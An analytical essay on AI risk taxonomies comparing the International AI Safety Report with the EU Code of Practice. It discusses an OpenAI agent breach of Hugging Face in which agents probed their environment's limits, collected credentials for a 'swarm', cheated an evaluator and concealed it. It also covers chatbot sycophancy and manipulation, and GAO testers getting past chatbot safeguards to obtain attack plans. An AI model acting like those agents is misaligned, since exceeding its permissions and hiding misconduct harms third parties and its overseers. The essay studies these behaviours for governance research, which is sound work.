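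OpenAI's own findings strongly support this reading. The company had monitoring software that reads the text a model produces while it works, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Staff also had warnings in May and June. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he didn't know the details of OpenAI's arrangements.

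Even if the system did what OpenAI built it to do, it could still have been misaligned. The Report counts a mismatch between the objective a developer gives a system and what the developer intends as one of the main causes of misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* makes almost the same observation as Tucker and colleagues but calls the breach a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways. The two sides disagree largely about what to call the incident rather than about what happened.

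Some of the evidence is harder to explain by poor security. In its first account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. In its August account, it reported that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords, access and information for a group they called a "swarm". Focus on a narrow goal doesn't obviously explain this behaviour. Other agents in the same situation declined to join in, so the test conditions alone didn't determine what an agent would do.

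Tucker and colleagues would object to relying on what the agents wrote. They warn that such text only reflects plausible output given the training data and the context, and shouldn't count as evidence of intentions. They also criticise the panel for writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, despite its disclaimer that such words don't imply a humanlike mind. Their warning about intentions is fair, but text can help to predict behaviour even if it doesn't reveal a mind. OpenAI's monitors, which read this kind of text, were good at detecting the dangerous activity when the company tried them afterwards.

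Tucker and colleagues prefer corporate liability as a remedy. The panel also discusses liability, but sees difficulties in proving what caused a loss, deciding what reasonable care means, and covering losses too large for one firm. Hugging Face's claim to compensation needn't depend on the debate about misalignment. If a chemical plant leaks, its neighbours want compensation whether a valve or an operator failed, but engineers need to know which failed so they can prevent another leak.

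### What would decide between the readings

The two readings lead to different predictions. If poor security explains nearly all of the behaviour, then properly isolated tests, working monitors and an honest way to give up on impossible tasks should make it rare and keep it rare as models improve. If training is producing agents with unwanted goals of their own, similar behaviour should keep appearing in new forms, and better security will only work until the agents are capable enough to get around it.

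OpenAI's experiments after the breach offer some evidence for each. The company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This suggests that the unusual test conditions mattered a great deal. But the improvement came partly from changing how the models behaved, which doesn't make their containment more secure. A 100-fold reduction may also leave a lot of risk. If agents had tried to break out in one run out of ten, there would still be about ten attempts in every 10,000 runs.

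OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model. As training went on, agents more often probed the limits of their environment and shared information without authorisation. The training reinforced at least the probing, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the July tests. A badly isolated test can't explain why the model already had these tendencies. A useful experiment would run models from different stages of that training in the same carefully isolated copy of the test. If the later models broke the rules much more often, that would be strong evidence that the training was at fault.

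Another experiment could test whether the agents thought everything was a game. Researchers could replay the breach in isolation and tell the models that the target was a real company with no part in the test. If the models attacked just as often, confusion about what was real would probably not explain the attacks. A fall in attacks would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the replay as a test might behave better for that reason alone.

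Evidence of concealment would also help show whether poor security explains an agent's behaviour. An agent that uses an open route to the internet may only be exploiting someone's carelessness. Poor security is a much weaker explanation if an agent behaves well while a monitor is working and breaks the rules when it has reason to think the monitor is off. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. This is some evidence of concealment, but one set of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is.

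Outside researchers have seen only part of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the breach, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the training in May and June, when the first message board appeared, and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI has since locked away the main model. This is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment without its help.

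## Whether manipulation is misuse or a harm to society

Manipulation is also on both lists, and it fits the Report's classes about as badly as loss of control does. Both full editions put it under malicious use, which implies a deliberate manipulator, such as a government meddling in another country's election. But a chatbot could also distort people's beliefs without anyone intending it, and people could lose trust in genuine evidence even if nobody had manipulated them.

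### Where the Report puts manipulation

Most of the 2025 entry on the manipulation of public opinion concerns people who use AI to make fake text, images or videos. Bengio explains that AI might help them because propagandists no longer have to choose between quality and quantity. A convincing article used to take a skilled writer some time, but a model can now produce thousands of articles very cheaply, and readers often can't tell them from human work.

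The same entry describes a different kind of harm. As AI-generated content spreads, people may come to distrust information in general, including true information. A politician caught on video taking a bribe could then dismiss the video as a fake, an advantage researchers call the "liars' dividend". He hasn't used AI himself, but he benefits from what millions of other people have done with it, which is close to the Report's own definition of a systemic risk. But Bengio adds that society may adjust how it judges sources, as it did after image-editing software arrived.

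The relevant entries in the 2026 edition are "influence and manipulation", under malicious use, and "risks to human autonomy", under systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Autonomy is a broader idea, the ability to set goals that reflect your own values and to act on them. One study found that three months after clinicians began using AI, they had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Nobody had manipulated the clinicians, so this decline belongs only under autonomy.

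The division is much less clear for chatbots that flatter their users or make them emotionally dependent. The manipulation entry focuses mainly on misuse, but also mentions products that companies have optimised for engagement and that reinforce harmful beliefs. The autonomy entry covers the same problem and cites some of the same research, including an experiment in which a biased AI model helped people write about social media. Bengio and colleagues use this experiment in the manipulation entry as evidence of AI's persuasive power, and in the autonomy entry as an example of people trusting automated suggestions too much.

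The International AI Safety Report seems to divide manipulation partly by whether anyone intends the influence, and partly by whether it affects a particular belief or the general ability to think and decide. These two criteria usually give the same classification, but they differ when a chatbot flatters a user into greater confidence in a false belief, because the effect is on a particular belief but nobody intended it.

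### What the Code's wording covers

The Code's definitions of CBRN and cyber offence mention malicious actors, but its definition of harmful manipulation, which concerns the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, does not. The definition could therefore cover a model that misled a minister without anyone's instructions, for instance to prevent the minister from ordering its shutdown. The Code also lists a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive among the possible sources of risk, which supports this reading.

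However, the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that a person or system has a plan. Suppose a chatbot learns in training that users prefer answers that agree with them, and millions of people become more certain of what they already thought. Many beliefs have changed for the worse, but there is no obvious strategy and nobody chose the targets, so a company could reasonably conclude that this falls outside the definition. But the Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not anyone intends it. The chatbot could therefore be deceptive in the Code's sense without its flattery being strategic.

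The definition also doesn't exempt the company that runs the model. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to illustrate the worry that companies could steer their users' beliefs. If a company did this deliberately and more subtly, it would count as malicious use under the Report's classes. Under the Code, the company would have to assess the risk that it would itself manipulate users, and it would be very unlikely to disclose its plan to do so.

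A single person misled by a chatbot falls below the Code's threshold, as does the pensioner in the voice-cloning scam. For example, a lonely man might talk every night to a chatbot that encourages his belief that the neighbours are spying on him, and eventually attack one of them. The company might still find the problem in its open search for other risks, where the Code mentions public mental health. If it learned that its model had been involved in a death, it would have to report this to the AI Office within ten days. The Code can therefore deal with harm to a single victim, but mostly after it has happened.

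| Case | Place in the Report | Harmful manipulation under the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| A political group uses AI to mislead voters | Malicious use | Yes, if it targets a large population |
| A company secretly instructs its own chatbot to promote a policy | Malicious use | Yes, if it targets a large population |
| A chatbot flatters users because its training rewarded this | Discussed under malicious use and systemic risks | Unclear |
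| One user comes to believe a chatbot's delusions | Discussed under malicious use and systemic risks | No |
| People stop believing genuine evidence | Discussed under malicious use | Probably not |

### AI against expert persuaders

AI models can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in text conversations that the experts and their audience have agreed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

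Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to the comparison group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point on average, which could easily have been chance. The AI normally sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters needed a minute and a half to write 54. Limiting the AI to human speed and length made much more difference than coaching, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

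The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much the AI can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across groups, while whether the claims were true mattered much less. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

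This matters for unintended influence as well as misuse, because a model that gets facts wrong by accident may be as convincing as one that a propagandist has instructed to state falsehoods.

The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The sums were tiny and the money came from the researchers, so people would presumably be more careful with their savings.

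Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found something similar in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a study with 19,145 people and seven models. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Most of the effect on opinions fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of 1.9 points is still surprising after one short conversation, but a campaign would have to keep talking to people to maintain the full effect.

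### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

These experiments provide little evidence about how often persuasive conversations take place in everyday life. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paying participants to discuss a policy ensures that they receive the message.

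Velez and colleagues tested both steps together. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to a new chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the topic only when it fit naturally into a conversation, such as after a question about jobs. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

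The single open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034). In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised universal basic income with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave all participants an economics news story and a list of suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

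But the covert messages also had little effect on the people who did receive them. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received at least one moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot typically wrote only 54 words about universal basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. This fits the finding that AI persuades by making many claims.

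Someone who secretly uses a chatbot to manipulate people therefore faces a trade-off, because a chatbot that argues more will probably persuade more, but users are more likely to notice. Participants in the covert group already rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the comparison group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

The experiment has several limits. It covered one policy, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, or slant its answers on many subjects at once, although outside auditors would then have more chances to catch it. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content.

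The experiment is also limited as a test of unintended influence because everyone in it, including the comparison group, used a chatbot. If ordinary chatbots already change people's opinions, they would have done so in both groups, and the comparison would not reveal it.

### From changed minds to changed societies

In the 2025 edition, Bengio reports that some experts see distribution as the main bottleneck for manipulation campaigns. Making a fake video is now easy, but its maker still has to get millions of people to watch it. Evidence in the 2026 edition is consistent with this. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people shared the content widely, and Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

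A chatbot's effect on a vote depends heavily on how many voters talk to it. Suppose a country has ten million voters and a chatbot can win over 21 of every 100 people who debate a proposal with it. If one voter in 200 has such a conversation, 50,000 people talk to the chatbot and 10,500 change their minds. That is about 0.1% of the electorate, which matters only in a very close vote. To move 1% of the electorate, the campaign would have to get about one voter in 21 to debate the proposal with the chatbot shortly before the vote, because the effect fades.

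The company that runs a popular chatbot faces a different bottleneck, because it already has an enormous audience but few of its users want to discuss politics. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. This could change if more people ask chatbots how to vote.

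There is much less research on whether manipulation changes societies. Bengio cites a review of 99 studies of fake news, of which only eight tried to measure direct effects. Those eight generally found that fake news had a limited audience, concentrated in particular groups. The shortage of evidence doesn't show that manipulation is harmless. Trust in information could also decline without measurably changing what individuals believe about a policy, and an experiment that asks people about universal basic income before and after a chat would miss that decline.

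### Influence that nobody intended

A chatbot can learn to flatter people without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being told they are right. Bengio and colleagues warn that such training may reward models for manipulating users. They also report that general-purpose AI often sacrifices accuracy to match a user's stated preferences, which researchers call sycophancy.

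Nobody knows how much harm this does. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI data indicating that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users at the time, that would be about a million people. About 0.07%, or 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania.

These figures count distressed people who use a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. Studies suggest that existing vulnerabilities lead people to use AI more. Some research indicates that chatbots may then amplify vulnerable people's delusions, but Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

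Research on AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversations, is also mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect on social health. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which came first.

Experiments provide better evidence that people adopt an AI system's mistakes and biases. In one with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors if this took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. In the experiment on writing about social media, 1,506 people worked with a biased AI model for about five minutes. Their opinions moved 13 points towards its bias, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. It was deliberate, but people who missed it would probably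 miss an accidental bias too.

Flattery can also reach users more easily, because a chatbot can agree too readily with its user in a conversation about anything, while the chatbot that argued about universal basic income needed a suitable subject. The evidence of harm is weaker for flattery than for deliberate persuasion, but the opportunities are far more frequent. A long experiment would help to show how much this matters if it measured how users' confidence in false beliefs changed with more and less flattering versions of a chatbot.

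Unintended influence needs different remedies from misuse. A company can close a propagandist's account or refuse to write his posts, but neither will make its chatbot flatter other users less. To do that, it would have to change the training, and users might like the result less. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a model to promote its users' wellbeing would require weighing what they want now against what they would want after reflection. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot for four hours a night may not want the company to shorten the conversation.

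### Whether manipulation belongs on a list of severe risks

OpenAI has changed its position on this question. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for dealing with severe risks from its models, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

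OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with persuasion in other ways, through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, investigations into misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The restrictions and investigations treat persuasion as something that bad or careless customers do. Only the Model Spec could do much about a chatbot that manipulates people without being asked.

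Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.

Persuasion probably meets the first of these criteria and perhaps the fourth. People have always made propaganda, but no campaign in 2021 could afford to have a skilled debater argue with every voter individually. The other three criteria are harder to meet:

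- Measurable: Researchers can measure how far a model moves opinions in a conversation, but OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. The tenfold difference between open and covert persuasion shows how badly a simple test could mislead.
- Severe: OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A rigged election might cause neither and still do terrible harm to a democracy.
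- Instantaneous or impossible to remedy: Opinions change gradually and often change back. The results of persuasion can last longer, though. In the fundraising experiment, the AI's effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months, but the charity presumably kept the original donations. An election result would also stand if voters changed their minds a month later.

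OpenAI's criteria are reasonable for a plan about mass casualties, but they almost certainly exclude harms to political life. The Code is more flexible, since a slow or partly reversible harm can still qualify.

The Act's first condition, that a risk be specific to the most advanced models, may be a bigger problem for manipulation. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points each time developers use ten times as much computing power in training. A model trained with a hundredth of the computing power would therefore be only about 3.6 points less persuasive, and it could still write much faster than any human. Of the four specified risks, manipulation may have the weakest claim to meet the standard that led to discrimination's removal from the list, although persuasiveness does increase with capability.

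Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. That division of labour would be sensible if regulators had the same information as the company, but outsiders don't have its conversation records and can't test a model before its release unless the company lets them.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion. He had considered it one of the best features of the framework's first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and he complained that OpenAI hadn't even kept it as a subject for further research. This last complaint is the most convincing criticism. A risk that is difficult to measure may not be ready for strict thresholds, but OpenAI created its research categories for capabilities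 it couldn't yet measure rigorously.

Google DeepMind made the opposite decision in 2025 and added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. OpenAI has since published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for all four of the Code's specified risks, including harmful manipulation. In its announcement, OpenAI says the document shows how its practices align with legal requirements, including the Code and a Californian law, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

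As signatories of the Code, OpenAI and Google have to assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks leave it out. OpenAI had dropped its formal assessment three months before the Code was published, and the Code appears to have restored it. This doesn't mean that OpenAI now considers manipulation as serious as a biological attack.

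## What the choice of list changes in testing and oversight

The Code's listing of manipulation has probably changed what at least one company writes down, since OpenAI now has risk tiers for manipulation despite dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It is much harder to establish whether listing a risk also changes how companies test their models or makes anyone safer.

### What a named risk sets off

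Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a new model that is unusually good at programming. Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the company has to work through a series of steps from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* before it sells access to the model:

1. It writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. In one, a criminal gang might use the model to attack a water company.
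2. It gathers general evidence, such as records of past attacks, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected.
3. It models the pathways from the model to the harm and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
4. It compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests were too weak or attackers can remove the safeguards.
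5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the company can't go ahead until it has added safeguards or restricted access, and then it has to repeat the assessment.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes at least five random examples from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score.

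The company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the four specified risks a "mandatory floor", which seems right. A lazy company could still rate every risk "moderate", but it would have to defend those ratings to an official.

The Report's three classes trigger none of these steps, so an official who reads its chapter on malfunctions doesn't have to run a test, meet a deadline or report to anyone. The Report can still influence the people who set such requirements, as its interim edition did when the Code's drafters were choosing which risks to specify.

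The Code's list matters much less once a model is on the market, because the deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on what happened rather than on the four specified risks. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company might therefore have to report a serious case of illegal discrimination even if it had decided before release that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk.

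Incident reports must also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, so at that stage the company has to consider how the harm came about.

### What the public tests cover

The Code requires model testing, which is only as good as the available tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well popular public benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) cover the four specified risks. It used five benchmarks that major AI companies commonly report and Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions, for a total of 194,955 questions.

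The Code doesn't specify which questions count as evidence for which risk, so the team linked questions to risks in two stages. An AI model first labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested, using 13 capabilities and nine propensities based on the Code's Appendix 1.3. A capability is something a model can do, such as hacking, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as making up facts. The team then judged which capabilities and propensities could combine to produce each risk. For example, they linked loss of control to autonomy, evading human oversight, self-replication and four others.

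| Specified risk | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skill |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

The 88.2% figure is misleading because nearly all of those questions test whether a model gets facts wrong or relies on stereotypes. Most of the questions on false statements come from a general knowledge benchmark that counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, but a factual error, such as the wrong date for a battle, is not manipulation.

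Counting bias as manipulation is odd but has some basis. Hacker and colleagues observe that the Code's list barely refers to fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation, and that entry does mention exploiting people based on protected characteristics. Still, a stereotyped answer in a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a model could change voters' minds.

The small numbers may also be too high. More than half of the CBRN questions are there because the AI model labelled them as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It gave that label to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which seems implausible for a collection of mostly academic questions. Most of the questions linked to loss of control ask about ethical theories, and a model that answers them correctly may still deceive its users.

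Prandi and colleagues checked the AI model's labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are good overall but provide almost no information about the rarest categories. If only 17 questions in nearly 195,000 concern CBRN capabilities, a sample of this size would probably contain none of them.

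The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Prandi and colleagues' survey lists SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark, among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but their analysis leaves it out. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR. The zeros in their results therefore don't mean that nobody tests for loss of control, but they do support the narrower conclusion that a company couldn't meet its duties under the Code by running these six benchmarks.

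### Later work on the same problem

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, started from the four risks and looked for public benchmarks to match. They took 1,188 questions from 19 suitable benchmarks and used them to test 18 models. To make memorised answers less useful, they reworded the questions and placed them in simulated work settings with invented documents and conversations.

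The models receive scores out of 100, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. When the researchers counted only a model's worst response to each question, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. The worst response matters because an attacker needs only one version of a request to work.

Seven of the nine companies in the comparison got their lowest score on harmful manipulation. Models may be least safe in that area, but the low scores may also be due to the tests. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the same harm as the originals, and this share was lowest for the manipulation questions.

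The ranking also depends on how much weight a reader gives to a model's general capability. Emmerson and colleagues combine a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A model with a safety score of 81 and a capability score of 64 would have an overall score of 81 if capability has no weight, 36 if only capability counts, and 54 if the two have equal weight. Someone has to decide whether a powerful, well-behaved model is riskier than a weak, badly behaved one, and the names of the four risks don't help with that. The Code gives some guidance by requiring companies to define their tiers in terms of capabilities and allowing them to add propensities.

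Emmerson and colleagues accept that experts could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk, and that coverage is still uneven. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports similar findings for tests of AI agents, which now cover a broad range of risks. Counting those risks overstates how deeply the tests examine each one, and the choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of models. A company can now find a public test for each of the Code's four specified risks, but a good score on such a test is still fairly weak evidence of safety.

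### From names to thresholds

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a company might turn the four specified risks into the measurable tiers that the Code requires. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code.

METR's tier for cyber offence is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. For CBRN, it is a model that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that kills more than 100 people. Loss of control has two tiers, one for automating AI research and one for the ability to sabotage the developer's safety work. For harmful manipulation, METR only notes that the developer should define a measurable tier, which suggests that this is difficult.

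Radiological and nuclear weapons are in the name of the CBRN risk but not in METR's tier. METR excludes radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to get. Its tier therefore covers the same two kinds of weapon as the Report's entry on biological and chemical risks. In this case, the Report's list and the Code's would lead a tester to much the same work.

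The safeguards in METR's example also depend on an assumption about how each harm occurs. For cyber offence, the developer protects the model from theft, checks the identity of customers who want advanced hacking help, bans criminals and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. All these measures target malicious people, and most apply only before an external release.

The cyber safeguards in METR's example would have done little to prevent the breach of Hugging Face, which involved an internal model and no malicious customer. The example lists more relevant measures, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and limiting an agent's permissions, under loss of control. A team that treated the breach only as a cyber problem could easily choose the wrong safeguards.

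METR's document is only a template, and METR states in the November 2025 version that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

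Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks tend to focus on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. Critics of short lists feared this focus, but companies were publishing such frameworks before the Code existed, so the Code can't have started it. The Code may reinforce it, although requiring companies to search for other risks should have the opposite effect.

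Listing a risk also doesn't guarantee that companies will have adequate safeguards against it. Stelling and colleagues judged safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies mostly described open research problems instead of measures they would take. But their scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice than its framework suggests.

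The Code's list probably makes the least difference for risks that companies were already worried about. By August 2025, a month after the Code came out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each added safeguards to a model because they thought it might have reached their own thresholds for biological risk. A legal duty matters more for a risk that a company would otherwise ignore, and OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the clearest example so far.

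A published risk tier doesn't show how carefully a company tests for that risk. The Code requires companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. Outsiders can therefore check fairly easily whether a framework includes all four specified risks, but they would struggle to find out whether the company spends as much effort on manipulation as on biological weapons.

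### Attack plans that fit none of the four names

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. It published the results that October in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). All four chatbots produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two helped plan a vehicle bombing intended to kill many people, one planned a drone attack on the electrical grid, and one planned an attack on the grid with firearms.

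Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce. The chatbots' safeguards reacted in every test, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got past them each time. Its investigators then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

These are clear cases of malicious use in the Report's terms, but they don't fit any of the Code's four specified risks. A conventional bomb isn't a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Shooting at a substation isn't a cyber-attack, though it could cut off the same homes. The harm could still be as severe as some harms on the list, since a vehicle bomb can kill more than 100 people, the number in METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons.

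A company could find this risk in its open search, for which the Code mentions public security and critical infrastructure. It would then have to decide whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. GAO's results can't settle this, because GAO tested only popular platforms and didn't compare them with older models or ordinary web searches. If only frontier models could help this much, the Code's list of four specified risks would be missing a systemic risk.

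The Report's headings aren't much better at covering conventional attacks. "Malicious use" is broad enough to include a bombing, but none of the eight entries in the 2026 edition is about such attacks.

The companies had safeguards against these requests even though the Code didn't specify the risks involved, but the safeguards were too weak. It would therefore also be a mistake to blame the chatbots' failures on the Code's list, although naming these risks might have led to stronger safeguards. In METR's example, a developer has to show that experts can't find a general way around its safeguards in thousands of hours of attacks, but only for chemical and biological weapons. GAO didn't test those subjects, so its results can't show whether chatbots protect better against the named risks. Repeating the test with a matched set of named and unnamed harms would be a good way to find out.

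### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Neither list specifies how much risk is too much, and the Code leaves that choice to each company. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. If one company accepted a 1 in 100 chance per year that its model enables a mass killing, and another accepted 1 in 100,000, they could assess the same four risks and reach very different decisions about the same model.

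British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

The British government helped to produce the Report, so it had a good account of the risks. But a country can't work out from a summary of evidence how many deaths or how much disruption it should tolerate, and adopting the Code's names for its four risks wouldn't change that.

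The committee's other concerns are mostly about legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with the voluntary cooperation of companies, which doesn't guarantee that it gets access before release or that anyone acts if it and a company disagree about safety. A government could give a regulator the power to require access and action whether its list had three classes of risk, four specified risks or something else. Much of the practical difference between the Report and the Code therefore comes from the law behind the Code.

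### What a fair comparison would measure

No published study seems to have compared the effects of using one list instead of the other. Comparing the EU with the UK wouldn't work, because their laws differ and companies often sell the same models in both. Comparing companies that signed the Code isn't much more helpful. Anthropic and Mistral both signed it, and they have the highest (73.5) and lowest (17.9) overall scores on Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard. Those scores don't show how either company would have done without signing.

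An experiment could separate the effect of the list from the effect of the law. Researchers could give 40 teams of risk assessors the same model, budget and time, and randomly assign half the teams the three classes and the other half the four risks. Within each half, some teams would have to justify their conclusions to a mock regulator, and the others would only write a summary. The researchers would know in advance about several problems, such as an agent that attacks computers without being told to, a chatbot that helps with conventional bombs, and a group of hospitals that all depend on one model.

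They could then measure which problems each team found, how much time it spent on each and whether its proposed safeguards worked. A set of problems made up mostly of pathogens and cyber-attacks would favour the Code's list, so independent experts should choose the problems without knowing which lists the teams will use.

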